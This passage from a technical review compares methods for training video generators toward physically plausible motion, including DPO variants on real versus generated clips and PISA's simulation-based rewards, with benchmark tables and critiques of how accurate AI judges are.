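|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVideo | 92.6% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 64.9 |
| PhyT2V | 91.2% | 69.7% | 64.3% | 65.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.2% | 69.5% | 64.0% | 64.8 |
| PhysHPO | 93.2% | 70.7% | 66.3% | 65.8 |
| PhysOPSD | 93.6% | 71.7% | 67.3% | 66.5 |

On OmniWeaving, PhysOPSD raised the joint score by a similar amount, from 62.9% to 67.0%. The ranking includes no method that trains on an AI judge's reward, so PhysCorr, PSDPO and PhyCo have not been tested under the same conditions. PhysHPO, the strongest competing method, shares its first author with PhysOPSD, which makes a careless re-implementation less likely, but the comparison still lacks an independent check.

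The scores came from GPT-5.5, not people, and it passed 92.6% of the untrained UniVideo's clips on physics, which leaves little room to improve. Either UniVideo makes very few physical mistakes on everyday actions, or the judge misses many of them. PhysOPSD raised the physics pass rate by one point and the semantic pass rate by 3.5, so most of its gain on this physics test seems to come from clips that match their prompts better. Supervised fine-tuning and PhyT2V raised the joint score but lowered the physics pass rate.

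### How often the judges are right

Evidence from robot videos suggests that AI judges overlook mistakes. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had four annotators with robotics experience check generated clips of robot arms and hands against six physical criteria and one for following the instruction. The physical criteria include whether objects pass through each other, whether an object moves because it is really gripped, and whether anything hovers without support. Such faults can be brief and small. In one clip, a cup moves with a gripper that never visibly closes on it. In another, from the generator Cosmos 3, both GPT and Gemini missed a subtle violation.

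Chu and colleagues used most of their 12,000 ratings to train a judge, WorldPhyReward, and kept 1,400 for testing. Annotators had marked 790 of these as satisfied and 610 as violated, so a judge that approved everything would be right 56.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right 66.8% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.1% and WorldPhyReward 73.7%. WorldPhyReward did slightly worse than Gemini on grip and support, the two criteria closest to ordinary mechanics.

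The judge also tended to miss subtle violations during training, so Chu and colleagues doubled the loss weight on the parts of each answer that dealt with them. Without that change, its accuracy was 66.8%. Gemini was similarly lenient in Furuta and colleagues' data, where it accepted far more clips than people did.

Judges built for other kinds of video agreed much less with human marks. Chu and colleagues summed the human marks on the six physical criteria for each clip and correlated the totals with each judge's physics score. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

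| Judge | Correlation with human physics marks |
|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0.08 |
| VideoPhy-2's automatic judge | 0.09 |
| VideoScore2 | 0.30 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.43 |
| WorldPhyReward | 0.62 |

VideoPhy-2's judge was trained on clips of people doing sports and handling objects, so robot grippers fall outside its training data. Its score here shows that a judge can lose nearly all its value when the subject changes, but not that VideoPhy-2's judge fails on its own test. A robot-video generator trained against such a judge would be optimised for something close to noise.

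A judge may also be less accurate on videos from a new generator, which matters because post-training changes the generator slightly with every update. Chu and colleagues tested this on pairs of clips that people had compared. WorldPhyReward predicted the human preference in 39 of 50 pairs from generators in its training data and in 38 of 50 from other generators. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on the other generators could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%, but there is no sign of a large drop. VideoPhy-2's judge got 22 pairs right in the first group and 17 in the second.

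The separate mark for following the instruction was useful in some cases. In one, the instruction was for a robot to lay a cucumber across a yellow plate, but in the clip from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the hand lifts the cucumber and puts it back on the table beyond the plate. WorldPhyReward passed the clip on all six physical criteria and failed it on the instruction. A reward based only on the physical criteria would have given it full marks.

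Frame rate also limits what WorldPhyReward can detect. It samples about five frames per second, and a ball dropped from rest falls 20 centimetres in the fifth of a second between two frames. A bounce or a brief overlap between two objects can happen entirely between frames.

All these accuracy figures come from tests on clips whose generators had not been trained against the judge. Chu and colleagues leave training a generator with WorldPhyReward to future work. Such training rewards any clip the judge scores highly, including those it wrongly approves, so a judge is likely to be less accurate on the trained generator's output than on the test set.

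## Preference pairs from real footage and human labels: RDPO, PhysHPO, PhyGDPO and PhysMaster

DPO needs a preferred clip for every prompt, and real footage can supply one without a physics judge because filmed events obey physics. A real clip also matches its own caption, which avoids much of the conflict between obeying physics and following the prompt that Meng and colleagues found in pairs chosen by a judge. RDPO, PhysHPO and PhyGDPO all use this idea. PhysMaster instead uses human labels on generated clips, which partly avoids the main weakness of real footage as a training signal.

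### The texture-versus-dynamics confound

Real clips differ from generated ones in camera grain, compression marks and stable fine detail, as well as in physics. The DPO loss doesn't specify which of these differences matters, so a model may learn to tell real texture from generated texture instead of correct dynamics from incorrect ones.

Suppose a generator makes a physical mistake in 40 of 100 clips, and each clip is paired with a real one. Bad physics then separates the two clips in 40 pairs, while texture may separate them in all 100. Texture also covers the whole frame, while a ball that bounces too high affects only a small area. The model can therefore lower the loss by improving texture without correcting the bounce.

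Reward networks may also use the amount of motion as a shortcut. Those in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) could tell real motion from generated or temporally corrupted motion, but the paper cautions that this does not show that they understand motion in general or that their judgments are independent of how much motion a video contains.

*LikePhys* (2025) controls for texture by pairing a physically valid video with an invalid one that looks the same apart from the violation. It adds the same noise to both and checks which one the model denoises with less error. Learning only the look of real footage should not improve a generator's score on this test. None of the studies of the four methods reports a test of this kind, so the evidence has to come from how the methods build their preference pairs and from ordinary benchmarks.

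### RDPO: passing real footage through the generator

*RDPO* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difference in texture by having the generator redraw the real clip. It adds noise to the real clip's latent, and the generator denoises it to produce the preferred clip. The generator makes the rejected clip from pure noise.

The amount of noise determines how much of the real clip survives. Qian and colleagues' first generator, LTX-Video-2B, uses 50 denoising steps, and the preferred clips go through the last 42 in the first training stage and the last 40 in the second. If the steps were evenly spaced, a clip going through 42 of them would start as 84% noise and 16% real video. The real clip can still guide the layout and movement, while the generator draws the fine detail in both clips of the pair. Qian and colleagues also add noise to each real clip several times and keep the version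 closest to the generator's own half-finished sample.

This makes the label less certain, because the preferred clip is no longer real footage. Annotators picked the more physical clip in each pair, and their choices matched the automatic label more often when the real clip had gone through fewer denoising steps. Training used 42 and 40 steps, which best hide the difference in texture but also make the labels less reliable.

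Training alternates between a DPO step on the pairs and a supervised step on real clips. Each of the three stages uses 8,000 pairs, built from a public collection of videos of physical phenomena. The table gives the Physics-IQ scores.

| Training of LTX-Video-2B | Physics-IQ |
|---|---|
| None | 24.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.63 |
| DPO on 1,000 human-labelled pairs | 24.70 |
| RDPO without supervised steps | 24.71 |
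| RDPO, first stage | 25.21 |
| RDPO, all three stages | 25.66 |

The full gain is 1.26 points. Qian and colleagues present RDPO as better than training on human labels, but RDPO used eight times as many pairs, and without its supervised steps the two methods scored the same. RDPO's practical advantage is speed, since the 1,000 human-labelled pairs took about ten times as long to produce as the 8,000 automatic ones.

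Qian and colleagues also trained a larger generator, Shopee-MUG-V-10B, on everyday scenes. Human evaluators preferred the trained model on all four criteria, with the largest lead on physical consistency. They report no Dynamic Degree score for either generator. For the larger one, subject consistency rose from 96.48 to 97.41 and motion smoothness from 99.25 to 99.61, but both measures can also rise when a video contains less motion.

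### PhysHPO: four kinds of comparison

*Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PhysHPO, which uses unaltered real clips as winners and varies what each clip is compared with. The method starts from 433,523 captioned videos. Two vision-language models remove animation and other footage that is not real, leaving 266,931. A language model then scores each caption for dynamics, heat and optics, and 59,076 clips are kept based on the product of the three scores. Removing clips with similar captions leaves 21,085. With ordinary DPO, training on this small set gave better results on PhyGenBench, a test of physical phenomena, than training on the full collection.

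The training loss is a weighted sum of four DPO comparisons:

- **Whole clip (weight 1):** The real clip competes against two generated ones. One is the most similar of three clips generated from the full prompt, and the other comes from a prompt with random parts masked.
- **Start and end (0.4):** The loser is the real clip with its first two and last two frames replaced.
- **Motion (0.3):** The optical flow of the real clip competes against the optical flow of the generated clip.
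- **Caption (0.2):** The real clip appears on both sides, once with its own caption and once with a caption rewritten to describe the generated clip.

The whole-clip comparison keeps the full texture confound, because choosing a losing clip similar to the winner matches the content but leaves the generator's texture in place. The motion comparison reduces the confound the most without removing it, because optical flow discards colour and grain, but flicker in a generated clip can still show up in its flow. The caption comparison removes the confound completely but teaches the model to follow the prompt more than it teaches physics. The start-and-end comparison uses nearly identical clips, and *DenseDPO* (2025), which uses pairs matched in motion, warns that DPO on such pairs can make a model unlearn real footage.

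Chen and colleagues evaluated the results on VideoPhy, the predecessor of VideoPhy-2. Each score is the percentage of clips that an automatic judge, VideoCon-Physics, passed for both physics and agreement with the prompt.

| Generator | Before | Ordinary DPO, same data | PhysHPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 18.6 | 19.2 | 25.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 39.6 | 41.3 | 45.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 33.4 | not reported | 41.6 |

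Ordinary DPO with real videos as winners added only 0.6 and 1.7 points, as one would expect if it mostly taught texture. On PhyGenBench, however, ordinary DPO raised CogVideoX-5B from 0.45 to 0.54, more than half of the way to PhysHPO's 0.61.

CogVideoX-5B scored 41.9 on VideoPhy when trained with the whole-clip comparison alone. Adding the start-and-end comparison raised the score to 43.6, then adding the motion comparison raised it to 45.1 and adding the caption comparison raised it to 45.9. The test has 344 prompts, so with one clip per prompt, the gain from the motion comparison amounts to about five more clips passing. Each gain may also depend on the order in which the comparisons were added.

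Fifteen volunteers preferred PhysHPO's clips to those of the competing methods. Chen and colleagues also tried prompts for impossible events, such as a cup vanishing from a table, and PhysHPO followed them better than supervised fine-tuning did. This suggests that the training had not simply taught the model to replace unusual events with ordinary ones. The paper reports slightly higher VBench summary scores but no separate Dynamic Degree score for the main comparison.

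### PhyGDPO: one real clip against a group

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PhyGDPO*, compare each real clip with several generated ones. They used a language model to select 135,000 videos with rich physical interactions from a million captioned ones. They then sampled 17,000 of these, taking more from the kinds of action that received low scores from VideoCon-Physics. Wan2.1-14B generated the rejected clips from the same captions.

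Ordinary DPO models the probability that one clip beats another. PhyGDPO starts from the Plackett–Luce model, which gives the probability that one clip comes first in a group. Let $f(x)$ be the logarithm of a clip's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. With a real clip $x^w$ and $m$ generated clips $x^{l_1},\dots,x^{l_m}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{group}} = \mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(\beta\,[f(x^{l_j})-f(x^w)]\big)\Big).$$

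This is ordinary DPO when there is only one generated clip. When there are several, the loss divides the downward push among them, and the largest share goes to the clip whose likelihood under the model is highest relative to the reference model.

Computing this loss takes $2m+2$ network evaluations, because both the trained model and the reference must process every clip in the group. Cai and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound that needs only one generated clip at a time:

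$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[m\,\gamma_j\log\sigma\Big(\!-\alpha_j\,\beta\,T\,\big[\Delta(x^w)-\Delta(x^{l_j})\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is again the trained model's denoising error minus the reference's, and $T$ is the number of denoising steps. In this version, the gradient for one generated clip no longer depends on the other generated clips. So although the derivation is groupwise, the algorithm that runs is pairwise DPO with a weight on each pair.

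The physics scores enter the loss through $\alpha_j$ and $\gamma_j$, which rise as VideoCon-Physics scores the generated clip lower on physics and agreement with the prompt. With the published settings, a clip with the lowest possible scores has about 2.2 times as much influence on the model at the start of training as a clip with the highest. A wrong score can therefore make training emphasize the wrong clip, but it cannot make a generated clip the preferred one in its pair.

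On VideoPhy-2, the share of clips that passed for both prompt adherence and physics rose from 12.9% to 16.3%. On the hard actions, it rose from 1.1% to 5.0%, which is consistent with an increase from two to nine passing clips out of 180. The PhyGenBench score rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The VideoPhy-2 scores come from its automatic judge, so they are not comparable with the 32.6% that human raters gave the same generator when VideoPhy-2 was released.

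Cai and colleagues repeated the VideoPhy-2 evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and the score rose from 41.2% to 55.3%. VideoPhy-2's judge scored PhyT2V, which rewrites prompts, and VideoDPO, which trains on pairs of generated clips, above the untrained Wan2.1-14B, while Gemini scored both below it. Since the two judges can disagree like this, their agreement on PhyGDPO is useful evidence.

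In a study with 104 people, 86.5% of choices favoured PhyGDPO over the untrained generator, and 64.4% favoured it over Google's Veo 3.1. Cai and colleagues give a margin of error of at most 2.4 points, but every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of votes out of 104. If each comparison had only 104 votes, the margin for the Veo comparison would be about nine points, and PhyGDPO would still be ahead.

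PhyGDPO does the least to reduce the texture confound, because every pair matches unaltered real footage with a generated clip. Participants had to choose the clip that better followed physical laws, but a cleaner picture or a simpler action could also have influenced their choices. PhyGDPO reports no Dynamic Degree score.

PhyGDPO's other tests suggest that the rejected clips are useful. On the smaller Wan2.1-1.3B, supervised fine-tuning raised the VideoPhy-2 score from 12.3% to 12.8%, while PhyGDPO raised it to 14.1%. On the 14-billion-parameter model, DPO with LoRA produced half of the total gain without the groupwise weighting or physics scores. The physics scores, added last, contributed 0.7 points.

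### PhysMaster: human labels on generated pairs

*PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates both clips in a pair with the same model, prompt and first frame but different random seeds. Human annotators then choose the more physically plausible clip. Since both clips have the same kind of generated texture, the model cannot lower its loss just by learning to recognise real footage.

Ji and colleagues chose human labels because they think AI evaluators have flawed knowledge of physics and inherit biases. Qian and colleagues make the same objections and add that a generator can exploit an evaluator's errors. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, but Ji and colleagues needed only 500 labelled samples. However, the preferred clip is only the better of two generated clips, so it may still be physically wrong.

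PhysMaster also differs in what it trains. It adds a network called PhysEncoder, which reads the first frame and passes a description of the scene to the generator as an extra input. The intention is for this description to capture properties such as material and support. Training has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the generator to use PhysEncoder's output.
2. DPO trains LoRA matrices in the generator.
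3. DPO trains only the final part of PhysEncoder, with the generator frozen.

The last stage uses the same Flow-DPO loss as the second. The gradient passes through the frozen generator and changes the scene description so that the generator denoises preferred clips better relative to rejected ones.

On VideoPhy's 344 prompts, physical commonsense rose from 0.29 to 0.40 and semantic adherence from 0.59 to 0.67.

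| Training | Semantic adherence | Physical commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no PhysEncoder | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| + DPO on the generator | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with PhysEncoder | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| + DPO on the generator and PhysEncoder | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Ji and colleagues credit PhysEncoder with the difference between 0.35 and 0.40. But the final model also had an extra stage of DPO, so the comparison does not separate the encoder's effect from that of more preference training.

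Annotators also compared the original, fine-tuned and final models. They chose the final model 66.9% of the time for rigid objects and 71.1% for fluids, compared with 7.8% and 12.2% for the original. Ji and colleagues do not report Dynamic Degree. The two clips in a pair can still contain different amounts of motion, so annotators may have rewarded easier movement. The rise in semantic adherence makes it less likely that the model left out the requested action.

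A simulation of falling objects provides the correct motion, so Ji and colleagues could rank generated clips by their similarity to it without human labels. The average distance between the generated and correct object positions fell from 0.107 to 0.053 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.047 after both DPO stages. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about nine tenths of that improvement, but for only 0.04 of the 0.11 gain in physical commonsense on the general prompts.

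### Training collapse and its remedy

Pairs of real and generated clips can also make DPO unstable. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reg-DPO*, using the 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan2.1. They aimed to improve general video quality, so they ran no physics benchmark. One training set has 4,932 pairs of human activity clips. Another covers varied scenes, with 12,000 pairs each for image-to-video and text-to-video.

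The cause is the weakness in the DPO loss described earlier. The loss still falls if, for example, the model's error rises by 2 on the real clip and by 10 on the generated clip. Du and colleagues saw both errors rise sharply while the loss dropped, and the videos developed a grid-like blur. Once the model separated the pairs confidently, the gradient also shrank towards zero, so further training could do little to correct the model.

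The texture confound may contribute to this. Du and colleagues value the large difference between real and generated clips because it makes the preference clear. But it also makes the pairs easy to separate, so the loss can fall quickly before the model has learned much about motion. Their experiments do not identify which differences the model used.

Reg-DPO adds the supervised loss on the real clip:

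$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Reg}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + r\,\|v^w-v_\theta(x_t^w,t)\|^2 .$$

If $g$ is the strength of the DPO gradient, the pull towards the real clip now has strength $g+r$, while the push away from the generated clip keeps strength $g$. Du and colleagues set $r=g$ throughout training, so the pull was twice as strong as the push. With this setting the outputs stayed clear, and $g$ fell only from about 125 to 90. On the human-activity test, evaluators preferred the video quality of Reg-DPO in 262 cases and that of ordinary DPO in 129, and saw no difference in 104.

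However, supervised training can reduce motion. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that the usual image-to-video loss does not explicitly reward preserving the amount of motion, so fine-tuning tends towards stable but physically inert clips. Du and colleagues measured Dynamic Degree for each method, shown here as percentages.

| Training | Image-to-video, human activity | Image-to-video, varied scenes | Text-to-video, varied scenes |
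|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 68.2 | 34.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9 | 59.4 | 40.8 |
| DPO | 56.8 | 68.2 | 49.6 |
| Reg-DPO | 54.3 | 67.2 | 40.6 |

Ordinary DPO on real-versus-generated pairs did not reduce motion in any of the three settings. This makes sense if the real clips move more than the generated ones, because DPO then pushes the model away from low-motion clips. Supervised fine-tuning reduced motion in both image-to-video settings but increased it in text-to-video, where the original model's videos had much less motion. Reg-DPO scored 1.0 to 9.0 points below ordinary DPO in every setting, so the term that prevents collapse also seems to reduce motion somewhat. RDPO alternates DPO with the same kind of supervised step, so it could have a similar effect on motion, but its published scores would not show this.

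## PISA: matching simulated falls in object masks, optical flow and depth

A preference pair records which of two clips is better, but not which frames or objects make it better. A simulator can supply that detail because it stores the correct position of every object at every moment. In *PISA Experiments* (Physics-Informed Simulation and Alignment), Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) based three rewards on this idea and tested them on one event, an object falling to the ground.

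### The dropping task

The generator receives a still picture of an object in mid-air and must produce a video of it falling and hitting the ground or something lying on the ground. Li, Michel and colleagues assume that the object starts at rest, that only gravity acts on it during the fall, and that the camera does not move. Without these assumptions, one picture would fit many different speeds and paths.

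For the test set, about 15 volunteers hung household objects from thin wires in kitchens, offices, parks and other places, and filmed the drops at 120 frames per second with phones on tripods. Each of the 361 clips starts when the wire is released. Annotators marked the objects in the first frame, and SAM 2, a network that follows a marked object through a video, produced the masks for the remaining frames. Another 60 test clips are simulated, and half of them use objects and backgrounds that appear in the training data.

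PISA uses three measures, each averaged over the frames:

- Trajectory error is the distance between the centre of the object's mask in the generated clip and its centre in the real one.
- Chamfer distance takes every point of one mask, finds the nearest point of the other, and averages the distances. It does the same in the opposite direction and adds the two averages, so it responds to shape as well as position.
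- Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks.

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) describes PISA's trajectory error as normalised by frame height, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the frame's height.

Li, Michel and colleagues tested eight generators, including Sora, Kling-V1.5 and Runway Gen3. Trajectory errors on the real clips ranged from 0.138 to 0.187, and no generator had an overlap above 0.080. In many of the generated videos the object hung in the air throughout, and in some it rose. The researchers had prompted the generators for a video that obeys the laws of physics, without slow motion.

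Those generators date from 2024, but later ones also have trouble with falls. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave newer models pictures of balls at known heights and calculated the gravity in each video from the time the ball took to land. For versions of Wan, Veo 3 and Cosmos, it was between 0.38 and 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. In August 2026, Jain and Wu tested eight generators, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, on five kinds of motion. All eight made larger errors in 3D position for free fall than for any other motion, including collisions between several objects. Jain and Wu attribute this to the fall being uninterrupted, so that an early mistake shifts many later positions.

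### Simulated drops, then rewards

The training clips come from Kubric, a program that combines a physics simulator with a renderer. Each clip lasts two seconds at 16 frames per second and shows one to six objects falling from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, sometimes onto a pile of other objects. The 930 training objects are 3D scans of household items.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning of Open-Sora 1.2, an open generator, with its usual rectified-flow loss. Li, Michel and colleagues tried between 500 and 20,000 clips and found that 5,000 were enough. The same training worked much less well when they started the denoising network from random weights instead of pretrained ones, so the fine-tuning relies on what the generator had already learned from ordinary video.

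The second stage, object reward optimization (ORO), continues from the fine-tuned model. The generator makes a clip from the first frame of a simulated drop, and the reward compares that clip with the rest of the simulation. Three versions of the reward each produced a separate model:

$$R_{\mathrm{mask}} = \frac{|M_{\mathrm{gen}} \cap M_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{|M_{\mathrm{gen}} \cup M_{\mathrm{ref}}|}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{flow}} = -\,|V_{\mathrm{gen}} - V_{\mathrm{ref}}|, \qquad R_{\mathrm{depth}} = -\,|D_{\mathrm{gen}} - D_{\mathrm{ref}}| .$$

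The mask reward uses SAM 2 to find the falling object in the generated clip and takes the exact reference mask from the simulator. In the flow reward, $V$ is the optical flow that the RAFT network estimates for both clips. In the depth reward, $D$ is the depth map from Depth Anything V2. A perfect match scores 1 on the mask reward and 0 on the other two.

ORO adapts VADER's reward-backpropagation method and adds the reference clip as an input to the reward. For the mask reward, the gradient runs from the overlap score back through SAM 2 to the pixels, then through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ORO keeps SAM 2's output as values between 0 and 1 because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves a mask of only zeros and ones unchanged, which would block the gradient. Unlike VADER, ORO sends the gradient through every denoising step. In a later comparison on a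 Cosmos generator, *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (Li, Jia and Chen, 2026) reports about 30 GPU-hours for each ORO reward and 21.5 for GRPO.

### A ball that falls too slowly

Suppose a ball 20 cm across drops from one metre, and the generated ball falls at half the correct acceleration. The table covers the first five frames after release and also includes a second generated ball that never falls.

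| Frame | Correct fall | Slow fall | Overlap, slow ball | Overlap, floating ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 cm | 1.0 cm | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 7.7 cm | 3.8 cm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 17.2 cm | 8.6 cm | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 30.6 cm | 15.3 cm | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 47.9 cm | 23.9 cm | 0 | 0 |

In frame 4 the slow ball is 15.3 cm above the correct one. Two discs of this size at that distance share 13% of their area, so the overlap is 0.13 / (2 − 0.13), or 0.07.

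If neither ball bounces, the slow ball reaches the correct resting place about three frames late and matches the reference from then on. Its average score over all 32 frames is 0.76, while the floating ball's is 0.07. The mask reward therefore penalises motion avoidance heavily, because it compares the floating ball with a reference ball on the floor, which is not possible with a reference-free reward.

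Once the two masks no longer touch, however, their overlap is zero whether the ball is 24 cm or a metre too high, so the mask reward's gradient provides little information about which way to move the ball. This is one reason to train the model to generate falling objects before applying the reward.

The flow reward can even favour the floating ball over the slow one, much as pixel error favours a missing ball over a misplaced one. The reward penalises both balls for the motion missing at the reference ball's position, but once the slow ball no longer overlaps with the reference, it also penalises that ball for moving where the reference shows no motion. Over the whole fall, with perfect flow estimates, the slow ball's error is about 1.8 times the floating ball's. A correct fall still scores best, but a model that starts with floating objects could lose reward while learning to make them fall.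 Again, fine-tuning first should help, because it brings the generated fall close enough to overlap with the reference.

### What each stage achieved

The table gives the results for Open-Sora on the 361 real clips and on the 30 simulated clips with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

| Training | Trajectory error, real | Chamfer distance, real | Overlap, real | Trajectory error, simulated | Overlap, simulated |
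|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.502 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.076 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| + mask reward | 0.075 | 0.183 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| + flow reward | 0.067 | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| + depth reward | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about nine tenths of the total drop in trajectory error and Chamfer distance on real clips, and it doubled the overlap. The fine-tuned model beat all eight existing generators on all three measures.

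The flow and depth rewards each cut the remaining trajectory error on real clips by another 12%. The mask reward barely changed anything on real clips and made the trajectory slightly worse on unfamiliar simulated objects. There is no result for a model that continued supervised training in place of the second stage (ORO). *Pisa Experiments*, the data release by Li, Michel and colleagues, contains a separate set of clips for ORO, so some of the gain could come from extra training data rather than the rewards.

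Li, Michel and colleagues conclude that each reward improves the aspect it targets. However, the flow and depth rewards both lowered the mask overlap. On unfamiliar simulated objects, the flow reward reduced it from 0.129 to 0.071, even though the object's centre was closer to the right place. The object's shape or size must therefore have become less accurate, or the object must have been missing from some frames. They report that objects sometimes blur or disappear after a collision in clips from their trained models. A missing object has no centre to measure, so its disappearance is more certain to affect the overlap than the trajectory error.

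Small sets of simulated clips have helped newer generators too. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained LoRA matrices for the 5-billion-parameter Wan on 100 clips of a single falling ball, and the average implied gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The model also improved on two-ball drops and inclined planes, which were not in the training clips. Jain and Wu fine-tuned Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated clips and reduced its 3D trajectory error by about 20%, with the largest improvement in free fall. They picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 clips they tested it on, so the 20% figure is probably a little high.

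### The same rewards on newer generators

Li, Jia and Chen retrained four newer generators with PISA's rewards, using simulated drops, throws, bounces and collisions. They applied the rewards directly to the original models, without a supervised stage first, and ran supervised fine-tuning separately. The table shows results for two of the generators. Error is the trajectory error on PISA's real clips, and motion is VBench's Dynamic Degree.

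| Training | Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B, error | Cosmos, motion | Wan2.2-5B, error | Wan, motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 40.7 | 0.128 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 42.0 | 0.100 | 46.5 |
| Mask reward | 0.090 | 40.6 | 0.092 | 45.6 |
| Flow reward | 0.087 | 43.2 | 0.090 | 47.9 |
| Depth reward | 0.085 | 42.4 | 0.089 | 47.0 |

Here the rewards alone did better than supervised fine-tuning. ORO may therefore have contributed little in the original study partly because it was applied after fine-tuning had already removed the largest errors.

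These results also give the best evidence on motion avoidance. The flow and depth rewards raised Dynamic Degree above the original level on both generators, and on the two others that Li, Jia and Chen tested. The mask reward left it almost unchanged. Although the flow reward can score a floating ball higher than a slowly falling one, it did not reduce motion overall. However, Dynamic Degree measures motion across the whole frame and on a general set of prompts, so it could miss a small object that vanishes.

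### Unfamiliar heights and distances

Li, Michel and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned a rule about falling that holds beyond its training data. For a camera that looks straight ahead, the object's vertical position in the picture is

$$y(t) = \frac{f}{Z}\Big(Y_0 - \tfrac12 g t^2\Big),$$

where $f$ is the focal length, $Z$ the distance from the camera and $Y_0$ the starting height. The same fall seen from twice as far away covers half as much of the picture. A model has to combine gravity with perspective to get this right.

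The test used single objects that the model had not seen, at distances of 1 to 5 metres and heights of 0.5 to 2.5 metres. Training covered distances up to 3 metres and heights up to 1.5 metres.

| Test conditions | Trajectory error | Chamfer distance | Overlap | Landing-time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 0.036 | 0.088 | 0.155 | 0.091 s |
| Outside it | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.049 | 0.187 s |

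The drop in overlap exaggerates the problem, because distant objects look smaller and the same error in position reduces the overlap more. The error in landing time is a fairer measure, and it doubled to about three frames. Longer falls explain only part of this, since a fall from 2 metres takes 1.4 times as long as a fall from 1 metre. The deterioration may be even larger, because the project page by Li, Michel and colleagues, *PISA Experiments*, gives the error within the training range as 0.049 seconds instead of 0.091.

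This fits the results of Kang and colleagues (2025) in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, where video models trained on simple simulated mechanics tended to copy the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Thozhiyoor and colleagues make the related criticism that PISA's measures record how far a clip deviates from a reference video but do not test the physical law itself. They propose dropping two balls from different heights in the same clip. The ratio of the squared landing times must equal the ratio of the heights, $t_1^2/t_2^2 = h_1/h_2$, whatever the scene's scale or playback speed.

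### One picture, several correct falls

The second limit is that a small object near the camera can look exactly like a large one far away in the picture, but the distant one may be much higher above the ground and take longer to land. Suppose the camera is 0.5 metres up and the line of sight to the object rises by 10 cm per metre. At a distance of 2 metres the object is 0.7 metres high and lands after 0.38 seconds. At 18 metres it is 2.3 metres high and lands after 0.69 seconds, five frames later.

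Li, Michel and colleagues built a training set around this ambiguity. They placed objects at random distances between 2 and 18 metres, scaled them to look the same in the first frame, and removed the shadows that might reveal the distance. If the height along the line of sight is $a + \beta Z$ and every distance is equally likely, the probability density of the landing time is

$$p(t) = \frac{g\,t}{(Z_{\max}-Z_{\min})\,\beta}, \qquad t_{\min} \le t \le t_{\max} .$$

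Later landings are more likely because each extra metre of height adds less fall time than the last, so the landing times of the distant cases are closer together.

After training on these clips, the model generated falls whose paths were each consistent with a real fall from the distance implied by the landing time. However, the landing times did not have the right distribution. The model generated 128 clips for each of 50 pictures. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, showed a significant mismatch between the clips' landing times and the correct distribution for every picture.

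Li, Jia and Chen point out that a test with 128 clips per picture detects very small differences, so the count of 50 out of 50 carries little information. A gap of about 0.13 is enough for statistical significance at these sample sizes. They instead measured the size of the gap on the four released checkpoints.

| Released checkpoint | Average KS gap | Spread of landing times, relative to the correct spread |
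|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.277 | 81% |
| + mask reward | 0.284 | 74% |
| + flow reward | 0.296 | 63% |
| + depth reward | 0.291 | 66% |

Every reward made the mismatch slightly worse. The two rewards that reduced the trajectory error most also narrowed the range of outcomes most. The rewards also narrowed the range on the newer generators. On Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B, supervised fine-tuning increased the spread from 71% to 81% of the correct width, while the three rewards reduced it to between 57% and 60%.

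The cause is the comparison with a single reference. Suppose 60% of the scenes that match a picture end with the object touching a second one, and the model generates contact with probability $p$. The chance that a generated clip agrees with a randomly chosen reference is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p ,$$

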